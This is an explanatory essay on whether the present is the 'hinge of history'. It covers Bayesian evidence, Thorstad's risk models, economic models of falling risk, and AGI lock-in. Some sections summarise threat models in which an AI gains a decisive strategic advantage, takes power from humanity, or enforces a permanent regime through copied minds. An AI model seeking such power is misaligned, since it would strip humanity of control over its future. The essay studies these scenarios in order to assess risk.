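MacAskill disagrees with Ord and Shlegeris about whether there were good reasons all along to expect the most important people to live early, and whether our importance suggests extinction therefore depends on who is right. If there were such reasons, we can infer little from being among those people about how many others will follow. Without them, being important in a long history remains an extraordinary coincidence, so both a short future and a mistake about our importance become more likely.

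## Weighing the evidence against that starting probability

Ordinary evidence often makes very improbable things believable, so a very low prior isn't enough to reject the hinge of history hypothesis. MacAskill gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards dealt face up in a row. The chance of any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who looks at the cards can be fairly sure of their order. The evidence for the hypothesis would have to overcome a low prior in the same way.

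### How strong the evidence has to be

The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds someone gave the claim beforehand by this factor gives the odds they should give it afterwards:

odds after = odds before × Pr(evidence | claim true) / Pr(evidence | claim false)

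A footnote in MacAskill's chapter instead divides the probability that the hypothesis is true by the probability that it is false, both given the evidence. That gives the odds after seeing the evidence, which equal the Bayes factor only if the odds beforehand were even. The slip does not affect his argument.

MacAskill's prior for a future of a hundred trillion people is one in a hundred million. Raising it to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill and the Global Priorities Institute give 10 million because they divide probabilities instead of odds, which makes little difference here. Starting from Mogensen's prior of 1.3 × 10^-5, the factor needed is about 8,500. But almost all of that prior comes from the chance that nobody will follow us, so raising it to 10% would mostly mean expecting extinction, unless the evidence also favoured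 a long future.

MacAskill compares these factors with a randomised controlled trial that has a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur one time in 20 if the treatment did nothing. Under reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of only about 3. He doubts that informal arguments about the future deserve much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

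The factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so a gap of three million times is smaller than it sounds. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough to close it.

| Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion | 1.1 × 10^17 | 36 |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 15 |
| 1.3 × 10^-5 | 8,500 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 (this century's share of MacAskill's 10%) | 110 | 5 |

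Fifteen good arguments would have the same effect only if they were independent, but most arguments for the hypothesis share assumptions about technology and the size of the future.

### Whether a trial is a fair comparison

A trial is a reasonable comparison for an argument about what some future technology will do, but a poor one for plain facts about our position, such as living early or on a single planet. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live and the million most influential are all among the first hundred billion. Living early then has a Bayes factor of about ten trillion in favor of being one of that million, because they are certain to live early and anyone else has only about a one in ten trillion chance of doing so. Even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that influence is concentrated in this way, and otherwise expects it to be spread evenly, gets a factor of about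 a hundred billion.

Even if influence is certain to be concentrated early, someone who lives early has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential people. Raising that chance to 10% would take further evidence that is about 11,000 times more likely if the person is in that group than if they are not.

Some of that evidence could come from ordinary facts about a person, because MacAskill's version of the hypothesis is about individuals. Even if the million most influential people were all alive today, a randomly chosen living person would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. If those million were also all among the ten million richest people, learning that you were that rich would raise your chance to 1 in 10, an increase by a factor of 800.

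The facts about our position are hardly in doubt, but the assumption that influence is concentrated early, and especially now, needs support. MacAskill's comparison has more force here. He points out that the arguments for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in are informal, that they mostly don't extrapolate trends or rely on well-understood mechanisms, and that few outside critics have examined them in depth.

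### Fishy as well as unlikely

MacAskill calls the hypothesis "fishy", which he distinguishes from merely unlikely. Suppose a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the diamonds, and so on. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any random-looking one, but only this order has a rival explanation, that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if the chance of that was only one in a million beforehand, it is now about 10^62 times as likely as a fair shuffle, because an unshuffled pack that started in this order would produce it every time.

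If someone seems to live at the hinge of history, the obvious rival explanation is that they have reasoned badly. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of reasoning badly about this subject, and bad reasoning has a 1% chance of leading them to think they live at the hinge. They then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that conclusion through bad reasoning. Suppose also that people who reason well reach it if and only if it is true. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, a person who finds the case convincing has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. That chance rises to 11% with a prior of 1.3 × 10^-5, and to 91% with a prior of 1 in 1,000.

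The rate of reasoning errors matters as much as the prior. Suppose people have a 50% chance of reasoning badly, and bad reasoning leads them to conclude that the present is unusually pivotal one time in ten. Then even someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and reaches that conclusion has only about a 1% chance of being right.

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect mistakes. The first is salience. People can see the importance of current events more easily than that of future events, which involve technologies and institutions that don't yet exist, or past events, whose results they take for granted. The second is motivated belief. MacAskill and Parfit both wanted the world to do much more to prevent extinction, so it would suit them for others to think the risk was high, even if it was low. People who have already reached a conclusion also tend to collect arguments for it instead of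 weighing both sides.

A stranger rival explanation is that we live in a simulation. Nick Bostrom argues that if advanced civilisations run large numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. If one civilisation runs a thousand simulations of the decisive period in its past, each with as many people as the original, there are a thousand simulated people for every real person who lived through it. Someone who cannot tell which they are should then be about 99.9% confident that they are simulated.

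Bad reasoning would undermine only our conclusions, but living in a simulation would also cast doubt on the observation that we live early in history. However, this possibility has little effect on whether to spend now or save. Simulated people can probably do little for the long-run future whether they spend or save, and if someone might switch the simulation off, that is a reason not to save.

### Whether people judge their own time badly

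MacAskill illustrates salience by quoting Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals without delay. Li Si called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warned that the feudal lords would otherwise form an alliance that nobody could defeat. He was right that the moment was important, though he probably exaggerated how rare it was. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell within 15 years, emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years. Li Si was also trying to persuade a king, so motive may explain the exaggeration better than salience does. One speech also cannot show how often people make this mistake.

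Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, ran a larger test using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them (0.09%) for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable seemed at the time, the researchers scored it on 22 features, such as its secrecy and whether the sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state.

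The score gave some indication of what historians would choose. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. The score classed 770 cables from 1979 as historic. Historians had chosen only 17 of these, along with 151 others that the score missed.

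The score picked out 10% of the cables that historians chose and 0.23% of the rest, which implies a Bayes factor of about 43. That is far stronger evidence than a trial with a factor of 3. But only 2.2% of its picks were correct, because historians had chosen only about one cable in 1,900.

The researchers then tested the philosopher Arthur Danto's argument that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not tell which events future historians would find significant, because that depends on what happens later. To approximate such an observer, they trained a computer model on the earlier cables, including their text. Of the 200 cables from 1979 that it picked, 27 were correct, which implies a Bayes factor of about 300. Another 83 dealt with the same subjects as the correct ones, so these figures may understate how well it did. It still missed 141 cables. It gave a very low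 score to one about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The study is weak evidence for that. The researchers chose the score above which a cable counted as historic, so the 753 wrong picks don't each represent a diplomat claiming to make history. Officials also mark cables as secret or urgent for reasons that have little to do with historical importance. Since all the cables come from the same seven years, the study cannot show whether people overrate their own time compared with other times.

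It better supports the idea that even good judgement produces mostly false alarms when people are looking for something very rare. If a factor of 43 applied to judgements about the hinge of history, it would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 4%, and one of 1.3 × 10^-5 to less than 0.1%.

### Whether any alternative is ordinary

The charge of fishiness is most persuasive if a less remarkable view is available. Karnofsky denies that there is one. Besides his point about slower forecasts, he argues that being sure humanity will never spread through the galaxy requires extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future generations, extinction or the behaviour of aliens. He puts the chance that it never happens above 50%, but thinks it would be strange to call that outcome overwhelmingly likely. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he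 adds that even if people stay on Earth for ever and growth only slows from here, we live at the end of the fastest growth there will ever be.

Karnofsky would find our situation less strange if the galaxy were already full of inhabited planets, since we would then know that we were not early, or if technologies such as space travel and computers seemed permanently out of reach. Instead, settling space looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already taken the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would make him much less confident, because whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

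His reply is weaker against the view that humanity will die out on Earth after a few hundred billion lives, because being among the first hundred billion would then be no great coincidence. Someone certain of that outcome may still be overconfident about the future. The reply is stronger against people who expect a vast future and object only that nobody is likely to live at such a special time, because their own view already makes them extraordinarily early. They can still deny that being early makes them influential.

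In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky works out how much evidence his claim needs. He gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. He puts about two-thirds on AI that can automate scientific research arriving by 2100. If that happens, he puts at least 50% on humans soon ceasing to be the main force in world events, and at least another 50% on whatever replaces them being able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the three gives about 17%.

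The sceptical starting probability is below 1 in 10 million, since civilisation could last for tens of millions of centuries. Karnofsky starts higher because we live early and technology has only recently begun to advance quickly. If a galactic civilisation will begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or has a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100, an average century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for its launch. He admits this is still about 100 times too low for his claim. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% takes a Bayes factor of between 180 and 430.

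He closes part of the gap with a report from Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led. The report estimated how likely AI with general human abilities would seem to someone who knew only how long and how hard people had tried to build it, and that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guess was 20% by 2100, mainly because people had been trying only since 1956. With Karnofsky's two estimates of 50%, this gives a 5% chance that AI makes this the most important century, before considering any details of AI research. The method is related to the rule Ord used for decisive events, so it also depends on when one starts counting, although Karnofsky says less than one might expect.

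Karnofsky also considers the objection that people have made exaggerated claims about AI before. He cites another Open Philanthropy review, which found that past excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts often overstate it. But he acknowledges that, throughout history, many people have thought their cause had global or even cosmic importance, and that most of them must have been wrong. He replies that readers should ask whether his arguments are better than theirs, or come from more trustworthy people. MacAskill doubts that people can make this kind of judgement reliably.

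Arguments as convincing as Karnofsky's can supply a factor of 180 only if they appear in no more than one in 180 non-decisive centuries. Civilisation is only about 100 centuries old, and little evidence survives of how people in most of them judged their own time. The historical record therefore cannot establish an error rate that low, so the arguments have to rest on whether the dangers and permanent changes they describe are real.

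## Checking the first route: danger now, safety later

A high risk of catastrophe makes the present a priority only if people can reduce the risk and humanity will be much safer afterwards. Supporters of the hinge of history hypothesis have written a lot about how dangerous the present is. They have written much less about why the danger should end, although their case depends at least as much on the danger ending.

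### How high the risk is now

Ord's case relies on the difference between natural and human-made dangers. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from these must be low. Ord puts it at 1 in 10,000 a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a similar estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the geological record and the survival of other mammals. We have no such record of surviving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI, and nearly all of the one-in-six risk Ord estimates for this century comes from human technology.

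That figure is Ord's judgement from 2020, not a measurement. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he went back over four of the main risks. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far".

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | His view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
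| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with goals of its own | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

Climate risk had fallen because the worst emissions scenario no longer looked realistic and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. Nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine, and the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026. On AI, Ord was worried by the race between large companies but somewhat reassured that the leading systems were language models, which don't have to act as agents. This reassurance is weaker now. Ord expected that people could build powerful agents from language models, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mentions that language models powered a recent hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

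Harford also explains why nobody can check figures like Ord's in the usual way. To test forecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock sets a precise claim and a deadline, then waits to see what happens. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Tetlock now works on a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 below 5%, and the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. Most disasters of that size would not be existential, so these forecasts suggest a lower risk than Ord's, though his covers a longer period.

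*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also gives low figures, based on a tournament in which biology experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated existential risks. Its author thinks their forecasts imply that a time of perils would raise mortality by only 0.002–0.04%. In the author's preferred model, mortality would have to rise by 0.12% to cancel the benefits of further science.

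Much of the disagreement is about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk, so doubts about the arguments for that risk weaken the wider case. Without AI, Ord's estimate would fall from one in six to about one in 15.

### What reducing the risk is worth if the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts a high estimate of the risk and asks what follows from it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

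v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of one in six, the future is worth five centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

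fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out, so a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is one in six or one in six thousand. When the risk is higher, a 10% cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%.

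A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save, in expectation, more than eight million of the people now alive. Thorstad is arguing against the further claim that the distant future makes this work astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty.

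He tries several changes to the model that might rescue that claim. If people could permanently cut the risk per century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, that would be worth only 45 centuries. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps more. With a risk of one in six, a 10% cut is worth 0.6 centuries by his formulas if value rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, 6.6 if it rises with the square of that number, and 109 if it rises with the cube.

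One might expect cubic growth if people settled space in all directions at a constant speed, so a large value does not strictly require later safety. But the figure of 109 assumes that expansion starts at once. If nothing grows for the first ten centuries, the value falls to about 18, because humanity would probably die out before the expansion began. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds that demographers expect the population to shrink, which makes early expansion less likely.

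### What changes if the danger ends

Now suppose that the danger lasts for N centuries at risk r, and that the risk then falls permanently to a lower level, which Thorstad writes as r_l. A future that begins in safety is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. The factor (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance that humanity survives the other dangerous centuries.

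If the risk is Ord's one in six per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the safe future is worth 9,999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 10% raises the chance of reaching that future by about 1.4 percentage points and is worth about 139 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.05 percentage points and is worth about five centuries. The table gives the value of a 10% cut, in centuries, when the risk during the dangerous period is one in six per century.

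| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 13.9 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 138.9 | 80.4 | 32.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's own table uses a 20% risk and shows the same pattern. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving. The other is in danger for a year, has about a 4 in 10^36 chance of surviving it, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

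The size of the present risk matters less than either of these, and its effect depends on how long the danger lasts. If the danger lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.01%, leaving AI out of Ord's estimate lowers the value of a 10% cut from 139 centuries to 62, which is still large. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, a lower risk makes the cut more valuable, because humanity is more likely to survive the 19 dangerous centuries after this one. The cut is then worth about 19 centuries if the risk is 5%, compared with five if it is one in six.

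In the model, a 10% cut in risk raises the chance of reaching safety by the same amount whichever dangerous century it applies to, because humanity has to survive them all. Seen from today, cutting next century's risk is therefore worth about as much as cutting this century's, even allowing for the chance that nobody will be left to do it. Once the danger is over, a 10% cut is worth only a tenth of the value of one century. A short time of perils would therefore make the dangerous centuries over a thousand times as important as later ones. Preferring this century to the next requires a further reason, such as a higher risk now or cheaper ways to reduce it.

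### Whether wisdom, space or protective technology will bring safety

The risk would have to fall more than 1,600-fold to go from one in six to 0.01%. Thorstad points out that people usually think the present is dangerous because humans have invented powerful technologies, and that future technologies will probably be even more powerful. Without a reason to think otherwise, one might therefore expect the risk to rise.

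Sagan thought the danger came from humans becoming powerful faster than they became wise. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither explains how gaining wisdom or virtue would reduce the risk by so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government that cared equally about everyone, it would consider the safety of 20 times as many people. He thinks this could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to it, which is far short of what the argument needs.

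This calculation leaves out the harm that rivalry between countries does. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion from 2019, argues that fear of conquest can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. A united world would have no rivals to fear and little use for nuclear arsenals, so unity could reduce some risks much more than 20-fold. However, this is not a reason to expect the world to unite.

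Ord thinks norms, treaties and institutions for managing existential risk could make substantial progress within decades, and mentions growing interest from the United Nations and former world leaders. His account of Covid is less encouraging. He had expected a clear danger to unite people, but unity lasted only a few months before the response split along national and political lines. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

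Settling other planets would mainly reduce natural risks, which are only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Distance might eventually help with other dangers too. Thorstad cites the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who notes that a civilisation spread over many light years could have years of warning before a catastrophe reached it from another star. But settlement on that scale is many millennia away. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, reducing it now is worth no more than it would be in a world that never becomes safe.

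Protective technology could work sooner. Ord describes machines that could detect an unknown disease before anyone had symptoms by reading all the genetic material in a sample. He also describes air filters and ultraviolet lamps that remove germs from buildings. These technologies work against new pathogens, require little cooperation from the public and help with ordinary flu. Vaccine development has also become faster. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one.

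Thorstad objects that protective technologies can create dangers of their own. A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord himself thinks researching such devices would be a bad idea. This objection does not apply to clean air, which Ord chose partly because it gives attackers no advantage. But clean air protects only against pandemics, and even with no pandemic risk at all, Ord's other estimates would still add up to about 13%. The total can fall to 0.01% only if every large risk falls to almost nothing, including any from technologies nobody has invented yet.

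### Whether richer societies will buy more safety

Economists have proposed a reason the risk might fall even if people don't become wiser. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. They call this an environmental Kuznets curve.

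In 2020, Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk. In his model, consumption raises the risk and a separate safety sector lowers it. If society divides its workers and researchers optimally between the two, the risk may rise for a time but then falls towards zero. According to the abstract, however, people may be unable to prevent an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy raises the risk strongly and the returns to research diminish quickly. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, but had not checked, that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

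Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for later safety, but has three doubts about it. First, the dangers that worry people most come from new technology, not from consumption. Second, moving workers into safety work may achieve little without new inventions, which can be dangerous themselves. Third, the model assumes that society makes the best choices, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer that others pay for it.

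Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence. They built a new model in 2024, which they believe Thorstad's criticism does not affect. In it, technology raises the risk directly:

risk per period = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the fraction of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. Both α and β are positive, and β is the larger.

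Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, x halves, and the risk is 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was. A richer society can therefore become safer without consuming less than before.

The risk might take a long time to fall. With the same numbers and technology growing by 2% a year, a society that spent all its growth on safety would need nearly four centuries to cut the risk from one in six to 0.01%. If it let consumption grow by 1% a year, the risk would not fall at all. The risk would fall faster if the gap between β and α were larger, but nobody has measured either. The model shows why a rich society would choose safety if people could buy it faster than technology creates danger, but this condition, that β is larger than α, is an assumption.

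Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model addresses one of Thorstad's worries about patience. They find that the best policy tends to make technological progress safer at any discount rate, so this result doesn't depend on people caring about the distant future. A generation that only wants to protect itself and its children may still spend more on safety as it gets richer.

They also show why stopping technological development would not be safe. If the risk per year stays above some fixed level, however low, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a world that stopped developing would keep its nuclear weapons and other existing dangers. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This conclusion is about technology in general. They accept that speeding up vaccines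 while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything.

Real societies might not behave like the one in the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk, and that people might lock in the values of a powerful AI before they realise that consumption is dangerous. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker argues that markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because most of the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

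*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds another problem, similar to Thorstad's but about how societies behave. People who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, so a high risk could keep itself high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a hopeful version of this effect, in which people who expect a richer future spend more on protecting it today. The economic argument is most convincing for dangers that governments recognise and can reduce at a known cost, and least convincing for weapons that countries build because they fear each other.

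### How likely later safety has to be

None of these arguments makes a short time of perils probable, but a small chance of one may be enough to support acting now. Someone who gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects the danger to last forever, should value a 10% cut in risk at about 1.5 centuries. That is 15 times what the cut would be worth if the danger were certain to continue. If the chance is 10%, the cut is worth about 14 centuries.

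Thorstad thinks we need a good argument to give even a 1% probability to the hypothesis that risk has recently risen, is still rising, will soon drop to almost nothing and will then stay there forever. Few quantities behave like this, and without any reason to expect it, he would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million. At that probability, it would add almost nothing to the value of reducing risk.

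But there are reasons, though incomplete, to expect the risk to fall later. The economic model describes how risk could rise and then fall, and some protective technologies already work. It also seems odd to be almost certain that risk rises sharply after 2,000 quiet centuries and then never comes down. A one-in-a-million chance of a later fall therefore looks much too low, though nobody has shown that 10% is reasonable.

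Uncertainty about the later risk makes reducing the danger more valuable than a middling estimate of that risk would suggest. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A 10% cut is then worth about 70 centuries, halfway between the two values in the table. Using the average risk of about 0.5% would give less than three. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point against Thorstad, and quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. But the result depends mostly on the most optimistic possibility, whose probability is very hard to estimate.

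Someone who thinks the risk will never fall should not conclude that it is better to save resources for later. Thorstad notes that resources saved for the distant future are also less likely to benefit anyone if the risk stays high, so it may be better to spend them on people alive today.

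## Checking the second route: arrangements that become permanent

A period can shape the distant future without threatening anyone's survival if people set up permanent arrangements during it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a time when small terrorist groups could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If a surviving civilisation without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, because the permanent loss is five times as large as the gain in safety.

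The result depends on permanence, since the effects of most political decisions don't last. For the present to be pivotal in this way, people must have a way to make arrangements last, and which arrangements will last must still be undecided. For the present also to be influential, people alive now must be able to affect the outcome predictably. There must also be a reason to expect all this soon. If the decisive contest will take place in the year 3000, people living shortly before then are probably better placed to affect it than people alive today.

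In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if many outcomes were possible before that time and far fewer are afterwards. MacAskill adopts a similar idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to highly advanced AI. He thinks lock-in shouldn't require that nobody *can* change an arrangement, because a ruler who could change society but never will has also settled its future.

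On this definition, part of the existential risk that Ord estimates also falls under the second route. MacAskill points out that an AI that took power from humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is comparing two futures that both contain a civilisation, so they cannot also hold that preventing extinction is the only way to predictably affect the distant future.

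### Bostrom's argument from a single superintelligence

The older argument comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In MacAskill's summary, people build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself further. Within days or weeks, it could become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Bostrom wrote that "the first superintelligence might well get a decisive strategic advantage", and that its goals would then determine how all the reachable resources in the universe are used. Those goals would reflect human values if people had managed to instil them, and would otherwise be the AI's own.

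This argument assumes that one system pulls far ahead of every rival, and that its goals then stay the same for as long as there are resources to use. Bostrom's "might well" leaves room for doubt about the first assumption. The second needs a separate argument, and for years nobody had given a detailed one. Karnofsky's case for the most important century also relies on the claim that societies could stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel, a physicist. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the question much more fully, and its argument requires neither a sudden jump in intelligence nor an AI much more capable than a person.

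### Copying goals and enforcing them

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world through their writing, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma they never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove this limit. People could store a whole mind that understood their goals in detail and consult it about new situations.

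Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting each one to match the majority. Suppose an item of data has a 1% chance of being wrong in each copy when the institution checks it. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With 11 copies, it will be wrong about once in two billion. This assumes that the errors are independent. A meteor strike could damage every copy in the same building, so the institution would also have to keep its copies far apart.

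An AI's values are harder to preserve than data. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could restart the original version of the AI whenever it faced a hard decision. It could present the evidence to several copies in different orders and see whether they agreed. If they didn't, a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider the question. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way if the institution stopped people from making progress in philosophy.

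They are less sure of this part than of the part about data. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all change. They also assume that people learn to give AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A regime that already dominated the world would find this problem easier, since it could use slow and expensive methods and forbid anyone else to build less reliable systems.

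MacAskill describes how such an institution might enforce a constitution. Its founders would train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to uphold it, and give it authority over the machines that do the work of soldiers and police. They would keep copies in many places and periodically restart the original to check that its successors still have the same aims. Past regimes have depended on human soldiers and officials, who could join a coup or decline to stop one. This one wouldn't, but someone would first need enough power to set it up. Two rival countries could instead build their machines to enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's AI and confirm what it was designed to do.

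### Removing death, rivals and conquest

Death has also limited how long rulers can impose their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin escaping this limit by copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Ending ageing would therefore do little to extend most dictators' rule unless they were also protected from the other causes of losing power.

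Even rulers who die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictatorship might create people who sincerely approve of it and need no surveillance. People might also learn to alter their own minds, and a religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt. These possibilities assume that people will want to make values permanent, and that those who do will hold power for a long time.

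Other states have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war. Foreign states can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, and began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that controlled the whole world would face neither problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could stay in control by watching people closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Global natural disasters are rare and mostly do damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, which an AI civilisation could survive by using other sources of energy. The main outside threat they cannot dismiss is an alien civilisation that is already stronger.

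The argument so far assumes a regime with uncontested dominance, so it doesn't show that one will arise. MacAskill argues that one could if AI progress accelerates sharply, because a small lead would then soon become decisive. Whether progress will accelerate that sharply is still unsettled.

MacAskill's argument about space does not require anyone to dominate. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. The original division of the stars would then have a lasting effect, whether settlers claimed them on arrival or bought them at auction. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so the division could happen soon after the technology exists. The argument is weakest where it assumes that defenders will keep their advantage.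 Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. In space, the advantage would have to last until no important weapons were left to invent.

### What has lasted so far

The obvious objection is that nothing people have built has been permanent. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the comparison helps only if the causes of social change are also weakening. His proposed mechanisms are meant to show that they are.

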